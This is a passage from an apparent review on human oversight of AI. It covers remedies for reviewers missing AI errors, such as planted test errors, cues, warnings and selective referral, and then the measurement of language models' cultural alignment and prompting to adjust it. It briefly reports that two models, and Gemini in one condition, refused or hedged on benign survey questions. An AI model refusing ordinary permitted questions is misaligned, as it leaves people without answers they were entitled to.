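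These findings could be consistent with Mackworth's, because feedback may keep people attentive over a long watch while also making them more reluctant to report doubtful signals. Summaries at the end of a block might avoid that reluctance. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable shift in willingness to report with such summaries, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

Experimenters can produce the opposite shift, toward reporting more targets, by giving false feedback. Schwark and colleagues told people that they had missed targets in some displays that contained none, and they then found more of the real targets. Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the number of misses in a simulated mammography task, and people became too ready to report cancer. In both studies, the feedback worked by changing what people expected. An employer using this method would have to deceive its staff,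 and accurate feedback would later undo the effect.

### Returning control to the operator

In adaptive automation, the system hands a task back to the operator for a short period and then resumes it. While doing the task, operators must look at the gauges, which may break a habit of ignoring them. They also get some practice at the skills Bainbridge expected them to lose.

The flight-simulator experiment gives this idea limited support. People whose automation had constant reliability caught more malfunctions after the experimenters turned it off. But the automation stayed off until the end, so the experiment didn't test whether people would have kept watching once it came back on. This matters because if an operator takes over for ten minutes in every hour and becomes inattentive again as soon as the automation resumes, the remedy doesn't help for the other fifty minutes.

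Manual periods also reduce accuracy when the machine is better at the job. In the example of 100 yes/no questions, the AI is right 85% of the time and the operator 75%. If the operator answered ten of the questions alone, the team would get one fewer right on average. That loss would be worthwhile only if the practice helped the operator correct more of the AI's mistakes on the other ninety.

### Inserted test errors

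Airports already use a remedy that shows screeners rare targets more often. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) suggests that frequent feedback from the system could improve detection. Airports have mainly used it to train screeners and measure their performance.

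Wolfe and colleagues interrupted a search for rare guns and knives with a short burst of trials in which half of the images contained a weapon and people received feedback. People then missed fewer of the rare targets in the ordinary trials. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) later compared such a burst with test targets scattered through the task, as in airport screening.

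In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. One in ten ordinary displays contained a T. About half of the students also had a burst of 50 test displays halfway through, 25 of which contained a T. The others had 50 test displays scattered throughout, all with a T. Students received feedback after each test display but not after ordinary ones. Both methods raised the hit rate on ordinary displays compared with a block without tests, with no detectable difference in the size of the benefit. False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout.

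A second experiment, with 160 students, showed that the benefit was narrow. Students looked for either a T or an O, and Becker and colleagues varied how many of the test displays contained each letter. Students' detection of a letter tended to improve more when it appeared in more of the tests. When all the tests contained one letter, students became no better at finding the other.

The third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students. Four-fifths of the test displays contained one letter and one-fifth the other. Overall, the hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The share of targets that students missed because they never looked at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. Students were not reliably better at recognising targets they looked at, and they examined about the same number of shapes before giving up. They had started to look first at shapes that resembled the more common letter.

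Becker and colleagues conclude from the steady false-alarm rate that test targets improved sensitivity, but this is weak evidence because the rate was so low to begin with. If false alarms started at 1%, a lower criterion (a greater readiness to answer "present") could by itself have raised hits from 68% to 76% while raising false alarms only to 1.8%. That would be about one more false alarm per student over the 120 ordinary displays without a target. The eye movements are better evidence because they suggest that students searched in better places, which a lower criterion would not explain. Wolfe's bursts may have worked differently, since Caruso and colleagues report that the bursts lowered people's criterion.

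These results do not show how long the benefit lasts after the tests stop. A fourth experiment suggested that the improvement came from how frequent targets seemed, and not just from feedback. If so, an organisation would probably have to keep inserting tests to keep the benefit.

### How many test errors an AI reviewer would need

The students in the first experiment who had scattered tests saw a target in 75 of 300 displays, so the tests raised the apparent prevalence from 10% to 25%. Doing the same for a reliable AI would take many more tests. If *N* is the number of real outputs, *p* the share that contain an error and *P* the share a manager wants reviewers to experience, the manager must add

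*n* = *N* × (*P* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *P*)

outputs with planted errors. For 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 1%, reaching 25% takes 320 planted errors, which increases the reviewers' work by almost a third. Reaching 5% takes only 42, but the experiments do not show whether so small a rise would help.

The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. Airport security staff know roughly what a gun looks like, but the most dangerous mistakes of a new AI system may be ones nobody has thought of. If practice at finding Ts made students no better at finding Os, practice with planted arithmetic mistakes may not help a reviewer notice an invented source.

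Planted errors also let an organisation estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch, even if they do little to improve performance. The estimate needs a fair number of tests. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the measured detection rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. The organisation must also remove every planted error that reviewers miss, because any left in place can cause the same harm as a real one.

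In the programming study, the closest trial with AI, participants resolved more of the planted defects after seeing their first results. But every participant saw the results, so practice could explain the improvement.

In medical screening, an alternative to inserting test cases is double screening, in which two people read each image. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reports in its title that inserting test cases "does not improve sensitivity over double screening". Test cases might still match double screening at lower cost. According to Becker and colleagues, double screening reduced the low-prevalence effect in one study but not in another.

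### Cues to likely errors

Software can also mark the parts of an AI's output that are most likely to be wrong. Good marks help reviewers locate errors, so they can improve detection without simply making reviewers more suspicious of everything. However, reviewers may stop checking the unmarked parts.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, and a reviewer working without marks finds 30 of them (60%). A second program then marks 40 of the errors. The reviewer now finds 90% of the marked errors but, having come to depend on the marks, only 20% of the others. The total rises from 30 to 38 (36 marked and 2 unmarked). If the program had marked only 25 of the errors, the reviewer would have found 27 or 28 at the same rates, fewer than the 30 found without marks.

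In general, let *r* be the share of errors that the program marks, *a* the reviewer's detection rate for marked errors, *b* the rate for unmarked ones and *u* the rate without cues. Cues increase the number of errors found only if

*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b* > *u*.

With the figures above, the program must mark more than 57% of the errors. A manager who tests reviewers only on errors the program marks will measure *a* but not the fall from *u* to *b*.

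A program that marks possible errors will also mark some correct outputs. In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, radiologists gave many more false alarms when the AI wrongly marked healthy images as abnormal. A cue therefore has to catch enough errors without marking too many correct outputs, and an evaluation that reports only how many more errors people found can't show whether it does both.

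### Warnings, responsibility and records of checking

Organisations often respond to missed errors by reminding staff that the system can make mistakes and that they are responsible for the outcome. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested both messages on 93 people, most of them students. Participants used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard rated two unsuitable applicants too highly and one suitable applicant too low. Participants could find these errors by opening the applicants' profiles, but not from the overview.

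One group read a warning that similar systems had made errors and an instruction to check all relevant information. Another read that European data-protection law required them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. A third group received neither message.

The warning about errors led to more checking. In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 pages of detail, compared with 8.3 for the group without a message. But the warned group did not choose significantly better applicants in either task. Its average score was 4.39 out of 5 in both tasks, compared with 4.10 and 4.46 for the group without a message. Scores this close to the maximum left little room for improvement.

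In the second task, the warned participants spent significantly more time and clicks only on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, where the dashboard's mistakes could not be discovered. They still rated their own decisions higher than the group without a message did (4.26 against 3.72 out of 5). A warning may therefore make people more confident in their review without making it more effective.

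The message about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices. Kupfer and colleagues cite an earlier flight-simulation study in which making people responsible for their overall performance reduced automation bias. They suggest that people may respond better to being responsible for how they decide than for the result.

Requiring a record of each check goes further, because an operator who skips one must leave a gap or write something false. But as Bainbridge objected about logs, people can record a number without taking it in. In the programming study, most participants who missed a defect had made some check of their own, so they could have truthfully ticked a box saying they had checked the code. On a more useful form, reviewers would state which requirement they tested, what input they used, and what result would have revealed a mistake. This would make them think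 about what could go wrong, much as cognitive forcing does, but it would also add time to the review of every correct output.

### Working with the AI's figures

Another approach is to make operators do something with the AI's output, in the hope that they will absorb it. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested this with people who decided whether a probe should land on Mars. A scripted "AI" proposed a path and showed six charts about it, on topics such as speed and heat. Half of the participants only looked at the charts, and the other half also had to mark each one as good, bad or maybe. All participants made a provisional decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final one.

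The experiment had two phases with 90 people in each. In the first, the AI's recommendations were always right, and in the second they were right 60% of the time. Marking the charts had no significant effect on participants' agreement with the AI in either phase, even in cases where the AI was wrong (*p* = 0.12). People who marked the charts tended to find the work more demanding and frustrating. Srivastava and colleagues call the technique effective with an unreliable AI but acknowledge that its effects were not significant.

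In a different change, some participants saw information about satellite positions, dust storms and the craft's angle of entry into the atmosphere before the charts appeared. This did make them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong (*p* = 0.0006). On average, those most involved with this information still agreed with about 40% of the wrong recommendations.

This result is stronger evidence about information than about attention. The AI's recommendations failed in particular weather conditions, so participants who never saw the weather lacked the information to notice the pattern. Those who saw it were also shown the AI's judgment of whether conditions were safe, which was always correct. Srivastava and colleagues show that people reject more wrong advice when they have evidence against it. Operators who already have that evidence on the screen but ignore it may need a different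 remedy.

Changing the question people are asked can have a larger effect than giving them more work. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people picked the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, and the chosen item was often the real target. But this method makes people pick an item even when a display has no target. When Gillies and Kosovicheva then asked people whether the item they had chosen was a target, the effect returned. Similarly, reviewers asked to name the most doubtful claim in every AI report could point to many errors and then dismiss them.

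### Sensing attention

If software could tell when an operator had stopped paying attention, it could intervene only then. Dissanayake and colleagues collected the data such a system would need from 36 participants as they reviewed code. Smart glasses recorded where people looked, a watch recorded their heart activity and breathing, and the computer logged their typing and cursor movements.

The heart and breathing measures did not reliably distinguish defects that participants resolved from those they missed. The glasses' pulse readings were too noisy to use. The watch recorded a gradual fall in physical arousal over the session, but participants resolved almost twice as many defects in the second half. A system that treated falling arousal as inattention would have sent more alerts as participants' reviews improved.

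A threshold for eye movements based on the whole group could also give the wrong answer about an individual. Across all participants, people's gaze paused less often when they resolved a defect (147 times per minute) than when they missed one (167). But among the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other, gaze paused about seven more times per minute on the task they got right. After the researchers allowed for time on the task and other differences, the relationship between pauses and resolving defects was too uncertain to rely on.

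The best signals that someone would resolve a defect were simple measures of time. People who resolved one spent longer on the task and went without typing for 62% of the time, compared with 43% for those who missed one. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the people who resolved defects were reading and thinking. But people also stop typing when they are distracted, and one person interviewed for the same study described watching a video while a coding agent worked. The figures also cover whole tasks, so they do not show that software could detect a lapse in time to prevent a miss.

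Even an accurate sensor might not reduce missed errors. In experiments that Becker and colleagues cite, an eye tracker showed people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, but they did not search more thoroughly, and the low-prevalence effect was as large as before. Planting errors tests a reviewer more directly, because it measures detection rather than a bodily sign that may accompany it.

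### Letting software choose what people review

The remedies described so far require a person to watch everything. An organisation can instead have software monitor every case and refer only selected ones to a person. Each referred case is then more likely to contain something worth finding, and the reviewer has more time for it.

Breast screening illustrates the trade-off. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives the incidence of breast cancer in Australia as about 115 per 100,000. Suppose software scores 100,000 scans and refers the most suspicious 10,000, which contain 109 of the 115 cancers. About 1 in 92 of the referred scans shows cancer, compared with 1 in 870 of all the scans. Radiologists have 90,000 fewer scans to read, but they miss the six cancers in those scans.

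The condition for cues also applies to referral, except that *b* is zero because people never see the unreferred cases. Referral therefore finds more cancers only if *r* × *a* > *u*. Here *r* is 95%, so if radiologists who read every scan find 75% of cancers, they must find more than 79% of those in the referred scans. Their detection rate will probably improve somewhat because cancer is more prevalent in the referred scans. The improvement may be modest, since cancers would still be rarer than targets were in most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed, where 2 to 5% of displays contained a target.

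Referral is riskier when an AI chooses which of its own outputs a person should check. If it refers only the answers it rates as unlikely to be right, nobody will review its confident mistakes. A separate program may catch some of these mistakes if it does not share the first system's weaknesses. Random checks of the unreferred cases can reveal a high error rate but not a low one. If 90,000 unreferred scans include six missed cancers, a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain none of them.

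Organisations therefore need ways to find errors that no reviewer saw at the time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing oversight into layers. A radiologist corrects individual reports, developers look for falling performance across many cases, and compliance officers check that the hospital meets its legal duties. Developers could, for example, compare the AI's past answers with cancers that doctors diagnose later. The comparison would come too late for those patients but could lead to a better system. The paper describes a framework but does not test whether layers reduce harm.

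Adding people to the same layer does not guarantee better monitoring. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulation study in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

### Comparison of the remedies

Of the remedies in this section, inserting test targets has the best experimental support for helping people find rare signals, although the evidence comes from students searching for letters. Among remedies tested with an AI adviser, giving people information that can expose the AI's mistakes has the clearest support. Several other remedies are supported only by a plausible mechanism or by research without AI.

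| Remedy | Evidence | Effect | Better sensitivity or more alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks and rotation | Mackworth's clock, without AI | Can restore performance lost over a watch | Not separated |
| Caffeine and exercise | Laboratory tasks, without AI | Some benefits, partly in speed of response | Unclear |
| Electrical brain stimulation | Many small studies, without AI | Conflicting results | Unclear |
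| Feedback after every case | 29 publications on visual search (Caruso and colleagues) | Can make people miss more rare targets | Fewer alarms |
| Returning control | Flight simulator with automation | Better detection while automation was off; no test of what followed | Not separated |
| Inserted test targets | Students searching for letters, without AI (Becker and colleagues) | Hits rose from 68% to 76%, with no benefit for untested targets | Probably better search |
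| Bursts of frequent targets | Simulated baggage and letters, without AI | Fewer misses of rare targets | Partly more alarms |
| Cues to likely errors | Chest X-rays with AI | Wrong cues raised false alarms from 51% to at least 80% | Depends on the accuracy of the cue |
| Warning about errors | 93 people with a simulated AI (Kupfer and colleagues) | More checking, but no better choices | No improvement found |
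| Message about responsibility | The same 93 people | No significant effect | No improvement found |
| Marking the AI's charts | 180 people with a scripted AI (Srivastava and colleagues) | No significant effect; tended to be more frustrating | No improvement found |
| Relevant information before the advice | The same 180 people | Less agreement with wrong advice | Probably better sensitivity |
| Attention sensing | 36 programmers with a coding agent (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Body and gaze measures did not reliably identify misses | Not tested as a remedy |
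| Selective referral | Worked example only | Less to review, but unreferred errors go unseen | Depends on which cases the software refers |

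## Cultural alignment between AI systems and the people who use them

An AI system may be a poor fit for its operators even if they weigh its advice fairly and stay alert. Researchers use the term "cultural alignment" for three different things.

Value fit means a model's answers to questions about values resemble a population's answers. A chatbot that treats religion as unimportant has poor value fit with a devout population. Researchers who study operator culture examine whether people from different backgrounds rely differently on the same system, whatever values it expresses. Norm fit means a system behaves as a particular team expects, for example in whether it corrects a senior surgeon in front of her juniors.

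A system can fit its users in one way but not another. For example, a chatbot could give the same survey answers as most people in a country and still be too blunt for a hospital there.

### Placing a model on a map of values

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, politics, morality and other subjects since 1981. Researchers can ask a model the same questions and compare its answers with each country's. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) did this with five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, which *PNAS Nexus* published in 2024.

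The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map places countries by their values, using ten survey indicators. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists them: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, views on homosexuality, views on abortion, national pride, and indexes of post-materialism and autonomy. A statistical procedure condenses the answers into two coordinates. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values.

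Tao and colleagues told each model to answer as an average human being, placed it on the map, and measured its straight-line distance from each of 107 countries and territories:

*d* = √[(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)²].

All five models tested leaned towards self-expression, and their values most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's values were 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's.

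A point on the map hides disagreement within a country, so other researchers compare whole distributions of answers. A common measure is the normalised Wasserstein distance. For a question with *K* ordered options, it is

*W* = [|*M*₁ − *H*₁| + … + |*M*ₖ₋₁ − *H*ₖ₋₁|] ÷ (*K* − 1), with *k* = *K*,

where *M*₁ is the share of the model's answers in the first option, *M*₂ the share in the first two, and so on, and *H* gives the same shares for people. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if all the people choose one end of the scale and the model always chooses the other.

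Suppose 40% of a country's people strongly agree with a statement, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree. A model that always answers "agree" has a distance of (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or 0.27. One that always answers "strongly disagree" has a distance of 0.67. No single answer can have a distance below 0.27, because people's answers differ.

### What newer models answer

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map exercise with 12 models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several Chinese models. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half, so the Western lean is not limited to OpenAI or to American developers.

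The exact positions are much less reliable. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model, Mistral-7B, by up to 2.41 units, which is about the average distance between GPT-4o and the countries in Tao and colleagues' study (2.42). With neutral instructions, GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at (1.28, 0.39), 2.39 units apart, although both models come from American companies.

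Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each pair of model and question. They added the spread of a model's answers over repeated runs to the spread over 30 wordings of the instructions, then divided the sum by the spread between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs (42%), including six of GPT-4o's ten questions.

That figure exaggerates the problem somewhat. If two independent sources of noise are each 0.6 times the spread between models, together they come to 0.85 times the spread, not the 1.2 given by simple addition. The ratio also compares models with one another, not with countries. If every model leaned West to the same degree, the spread between them would be small and the ratio high, however far they all were from Jordan. The 42% is a good reason to distrust rankings of individual models, but it does not undermine the finding that the models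 share a lean.

The choice of questionnaire may matter more. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a study by Masoud and colleagues in which GPT-4's answers to a different survey of values matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

Of these measurements, the one in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) used the most questions. It compared the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B to 101 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 13 countries. When the prompt was in English and named no country, the average distance was between 0.31 and 0.37, depending on the model. The study's 21,008 responses include only one for each combination of question, country, prompt and model, so part of the distance reflects disagreement among the people in each country, as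 in the example above, and would remain even if a model always gave the best single answer.

A model does not necessarily fit the country where it was built. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared models from the United States, Poland and China with survey answers from the same three countries. No model showed a home-country advantage. The worst fit of the nine model-country pairings was between the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, and the Chinese population, at 0.436. Qwen3-4B is much smaller than the other two models, which might explain why it did badly in general but not why it did worst on China.

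### Why survey answers may not predict advice

People's answers to the World Values Survey have some connection with how they behave, but Tao and colleagues warn that a model's answers might not predict what it does in ordinary conversations. The survey format is part of the difficulty, since models forced to pick an option can answer differently than when they are free to respond as they like (Röttger and colleagues, cited in *Calibrated to Whom?*).

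*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that replaces direct questions with scenarios about behaviour and converts the model's choices into positions on the same map. Choosing what to do in a scenario is closer to giving advice, but the scenarios still concern the same ten topics. Few decisions in a human-AI team depend on those topics. For example, a radiologist can't use a model's view of abortion to judge whether it can recognise a fracture.

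Respect for authority is relevant because it might affect whether an AI encourages a nurse to question a doctor's order. But a model could give respect for authority a low rating and still tell every nurse to follow the doctor, because its developer had trained it to be cautious about medicine. To find out what the model would advise, a researcher would have to give it the nurse's problem and record its answer.

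### Hofstede's dimensions

Researchers who study operators often describe culture using dimensions developed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Three of these dimensions appear below, with the country scores (0 to 100) that Chien and colleagues used in an experiment described in the next part.

| Dimension | Meaning | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Accepting that power is unequal and that less powerful people should follow instructions | 40 | 58 | 66 |
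| Individualism | Looking after oneself and close family, as opposed to a larger group that expects loyalty | 91 | 17 | 37 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Feeling threatened by unclear or unknown situations | 46 | 69 | 85 |

Two further dimensions are long-term orientation, which concerns persistence and planning, and masculinity, which Hofstede uses to mean valuing achievement and competition over care and cooperation.

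These scores describe countries, and inferring an individual's character from a national average is an error known as the ecological fallacy. Suppose people's individualism follows a bell curve of the same width in two countries, with averages half a standard deviation apart. A person picked at random from the more individualist country will be more individualist than a person picked at random from the other only 64% of the time. A company that adapted its software to users' nationality would therefore often adapt it wrongly for individual users.

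A pattern between countries can even reverse within them. People in countries with high power distance might trust AI less on average because the systems sold there are worse, even if the people who defer most to authority within each country trust it more than others do. Using the national averages to predict how deference relates to an individual's trust would then give the wrong direction.

Countries also differ in ways that have little to do with values. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) report that a country's political regime is linked to its acceptance of AI even after accounting for individualism. Finding that people in two countries treat an AI differently therefore doesn't by itself show that culture is the reason.

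### One system in three countries

In *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues ran the same experiment with 120 students in each of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. They chose these countries to represent dignity, face and honour cultures, respectively. In this psychological theory, people's sense of worth comes from within in dignity cultures, from others' judgment in face cultures, and from both in honour cultures. The theory also holds that people in honour cultures are slow to trust and quick to look for betrayal.

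Each student supervised five simulated drones. When a drone reached its destination, the student saw a blurred image and had to decide whether it contained a particular target. An automated target finder marked suspicious objects and used colour to show how likely a target was. The student could accept its suggestion, reject it, or wait three seconds for a sharper image. The finder was right 80% of the time for half of the students and 60% for the others.

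| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trust in automation, before the task (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Checks of the sharper image, per target task | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| Wrongly followed the finder after its first failure | 33% | 34% | 45% |

The Turkish students trusted the system least, but they also checked it least and were the most likely to follow it wrongly after its first failure. Chien and colleagues had predicted that the Turkish students would be slower to trust the system than the other two groups, and that both the Turkish and the Taiwanese students would check it more than the Americans. An employer who looked for complacent operators in the group with the highest trust scores would have missed the group that checked the system least.

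The American and Taiwanese students performed almost identically, although their countries lie at opposite ends of the individualism scale, so individualism alone can't explain why the Turkish group differed. Each country's students also came from a single university, and the Turkish group was 79% women, compared with 67% in the other two. Differences in selection, motivation or experience with similar games could have produced the gap.

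The differences are less certain than the published *p*-values suggest. The reported statistics imply 720 separate observations, but only 360 students took part, each doing two sessions. Counting one person's two sessions as if they came from different people makes chance differences look more convincing.

When the finder was right 60% of the time, all three groups of students did better than the finder alone, with 75 to 80% of their decisions correct. When it was right 80% of the time, 78 to 84% of their decisions were correct. Nobody did the task without the finder, so the experiment can't show whether any group achieved complementarity.

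Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2016) found in *Relation between trust attitudes towards automation, Hofstede's cultural dimensions* that individual differences also significantly affected trust in automation among Americans, Taiwanese and Turks alike.

### Measuring culture person by person

Researchers can avoid the ecological fallacy by measuring each operator's values directly. Schwanz, Lui and colleagues (2025) did so at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in *The Impact of Cultural Values on Human-AI Collaboration in a Decision-Making Task*. They recruited 103 participants, about 81% of them South Asian, at a university in the American Midwest and used a questionnaire to score each one on Hofstede's five dimensions.

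Participants then saw a display of small squares and diamonds for three seconds and decided which shape was more common. On some trials a large square or diamond surrounded the small shapes, and participants had to ignore it. They completed 1,155 trials in all, some without help, some with an AI that was 80% accurate and some with one that was 60% accurate.

Accuracy was 93% in all three conditions. People were much better at the task than either AI, so they had little to gain from the advice, and always following the better AI would have lowered their accuracy by 13 percentage points. The better AI made them only two or three hundredths of a second faster.

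The links with cultural values are harder to interpret. Without an AI, people who scored higher on long-term orientation were less accurate. People who scored higher on collectivism were also less accurate without an AI, but only when a large shape surrounded the small ones. These links disappeared when people had an AI. Schwanz and colleagues infer that these people benefited from using the AI whether or not it was accurate. But average accuracy did not rise with the AI, so any benefit must have been either too small to detect or offset by other people doing worse.

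The paper's abstract reports that higher power distance predicted better performance without AI and with the accurate AI. In the detailed results, better performance means faster responses, since power distance had no significant link with accuracy. Schwanz and colleagues suggest that people high in power distance treated the accurate AI as an authority. That explanation seems unnecessary, because these people were about as fast without AI as with the accurate AI.

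### A nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. This is the public survey from which Kahn and colleagues later drew the young adults they compared with West Point cadets. Participants did the aircraft task described earlier. In eight of the nine conditions, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst after their first answer and could then change it. The ninth was a control without advice.

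Horowitz and Kahn gave each country its own baseline in the statistical model so that national differences would not distort the other results. They did not design the experiment to compare cultures, despite the size of its sample. They did not report how the countries differed or measure cultural values.

Their main finding is that willingness to follow AI advice varied with knowledge of AI. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was correct, so these rates don't measure the quality of decisions.

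### The norms of a team

Norm fit has the least evidence behind it. None of the experiments above varied whether an AI followed a team's customs, such as who may challenge whom. That custom matters both when an AI disagrees with a senior person and when a junior person disagrees with an AI that management has chosen.

Horowitz and Kahn mention a case of the second kind, in which failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003. The organisational practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely. An AI that fitted this practice perfectly would not have made it safer. A team may sometimes need a system that disrupts its norms, like the design described earlier that uses a language model to present junior employees' objections.

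Kahn and colleagues argue that military training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce automation bias. Their cadets changed their answers less often than the public. But the cadets also performed better in practice and had passed a selective admissions process, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of military norms or training.

### Does a mismatch worsen decisions?

To show that a cultural mismatch harms decisions, an experimenter needs at least two groups of operators and two equally accurate versions of an AI, each fitted to one group. Suppose the results were as follows.

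| | AI fitted to group A | AI fitted to group B |
|---|---|---|
| Operators from group A | 84% correct | 80% correct |
| Operators from group B | 78% correct | 82% correct |

Each group scores four percentage points higher with the AI fitted to it, which is evidence that a mismatch lowers performance. If group A had scored 84% with both versions and group B 80% with both, the groups would differ, but fit would have no effect.

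Chien and colleagues, Schwanz and colleagues, and Horowitz and Kahn all compared people who used the same kind of system. Their studies show that groups of operators can differ in trust, checking and accuracy. The surveys show that language models' answers fit the values of some populations better than others, but they did not include operators. These studies therefore give no direct evidence that a mismatch in national culture between AI systems and their operators makes a team's decisions worse.

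The experiment with politically biased assistants, described earlier, came closer to the necessary design because it varied how well an assistant's politics matched its user's and measured performance. People gained more from an assistant whose politics opposed their own. Political leaning is only one part of culture, but the result suggests that a cultural mismatch does not always do harm.

### Telling the model whose culture to use

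The simplest remedy is cultural prompting, in which the user or developer names a culture in the instructions. Tao and colleagues asked models to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. This reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and the survey answers from 2.42 to 1.57, and the distance for Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36. GPT-4o's answers moved closer to the survey answers for 71% of countries and territories.

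For the rest, prompting did not help or made the fit worse. GPT-4o matched Finland almost perfectly by default, but prompting increased its distance from 0.20 to 2.43. This may be because a model told to be Finnish exaggerates whatever it associates with Finland. Wedgwood and colleagues cite work by Durmus and colleagues in which naming a country led models to give stereotyped justifications.

Wedgwood and colleagues compared four prompts, and the wording made a large difference. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to people's, compared with asking in English without naming a country. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

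| Model | Ask in the local language | Say where the user is from | Answer as a person from the country | Predict such a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Telling the model where the user is from is the closest of these methods to ordinary use, and it helped little. It changed the answers by 0.15 to 0.17 on average, but much of that change was not towards the answers people in the country gave. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. These models apparently contain more information about a country's values than their answers reflect when they are told only that a user lives there. Gemini's results in the prediction condition leave out about a fifth of the questions,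 because it hedged or refused to answer them.

The gains were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and smaller on trust in institutions and democracy. That is unfortunate for workplaces, where attitudes to institutions and authority probably matter more than religious belief.

Evidence is mixed on whether using the local language improves cultural alignment. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes an earlier study of Arabic and English in which models fitted a culture better when researchers used its dominant language and the models had suitable training data. In the table above, the local language helped only Gemini, and only slightly.

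### Training on local data

Developers can also change the model itself. Czolgowski and Iyasele further trained each model on survey data for the five demographic groups it fitted worst. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training used fewer than 1,200 examples and took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

Training reduced the Polish model's misfit by 16.8% and improved its fit for all five target groups. However, the groups it fitted worst changed from older Americans to older Chinese people. The training had moved part of the problem to people outside the target groups, so a developer who tested only those five groups would have reported a success.

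*Self-Alignment* (2024) proposes adding examples based on a country's survey answers to the prompt, which requires no retraining. All these remedies are designed to improve a model's survey answers. A developer would need to test with real decisions whether they also improve the advice a model gives to a nurse or a loan officer.

### Explanations and operator training

An organisation could change how the model explains itself without changing the model's values. *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) compared how 120 people from each of the same three countries used an automated route planner. One version highlighted conflicts between routes and left the user to solve them. Another asked permission to change a route. A third highlighted the conflicts and asked permission, so that users could see the reason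 for the request. The results supported the researchers' view that people decide whether to use automation mainly from what they can see of how it works, and rely on trust when they can't see enough.

If that is right, clearer displays might reduce cultural differences by giving people less need to rely on trust. But the experiment compared fixed designs, so it did not test whether explanations adapted to each culture work better than one good explanation for everybody.

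After the drone experiment, Chien and colleagues recommended customised training for people from honour cultures, with more theory and longer practice, but they did not test it. The Turkish students' main difficulty was telling the finder's correct suggestions from its errors, so practice with feedback might help them, but it might help American students just as much. Choosing people for training by their measured performance rather than their nationality would be fairer and would avoid the ecological fallacy.

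A short course on AI could also lead people to rely on it too much. In Horowitz and Kahn's data, people with a moderate background in AI followed its advice more readily than those with almost none. This correlation does not show that a little teaching causes over-reliance, but an organisation should test operators on cases where the AI is wrong before assuming its course has worked.

### When a closer fit does harm

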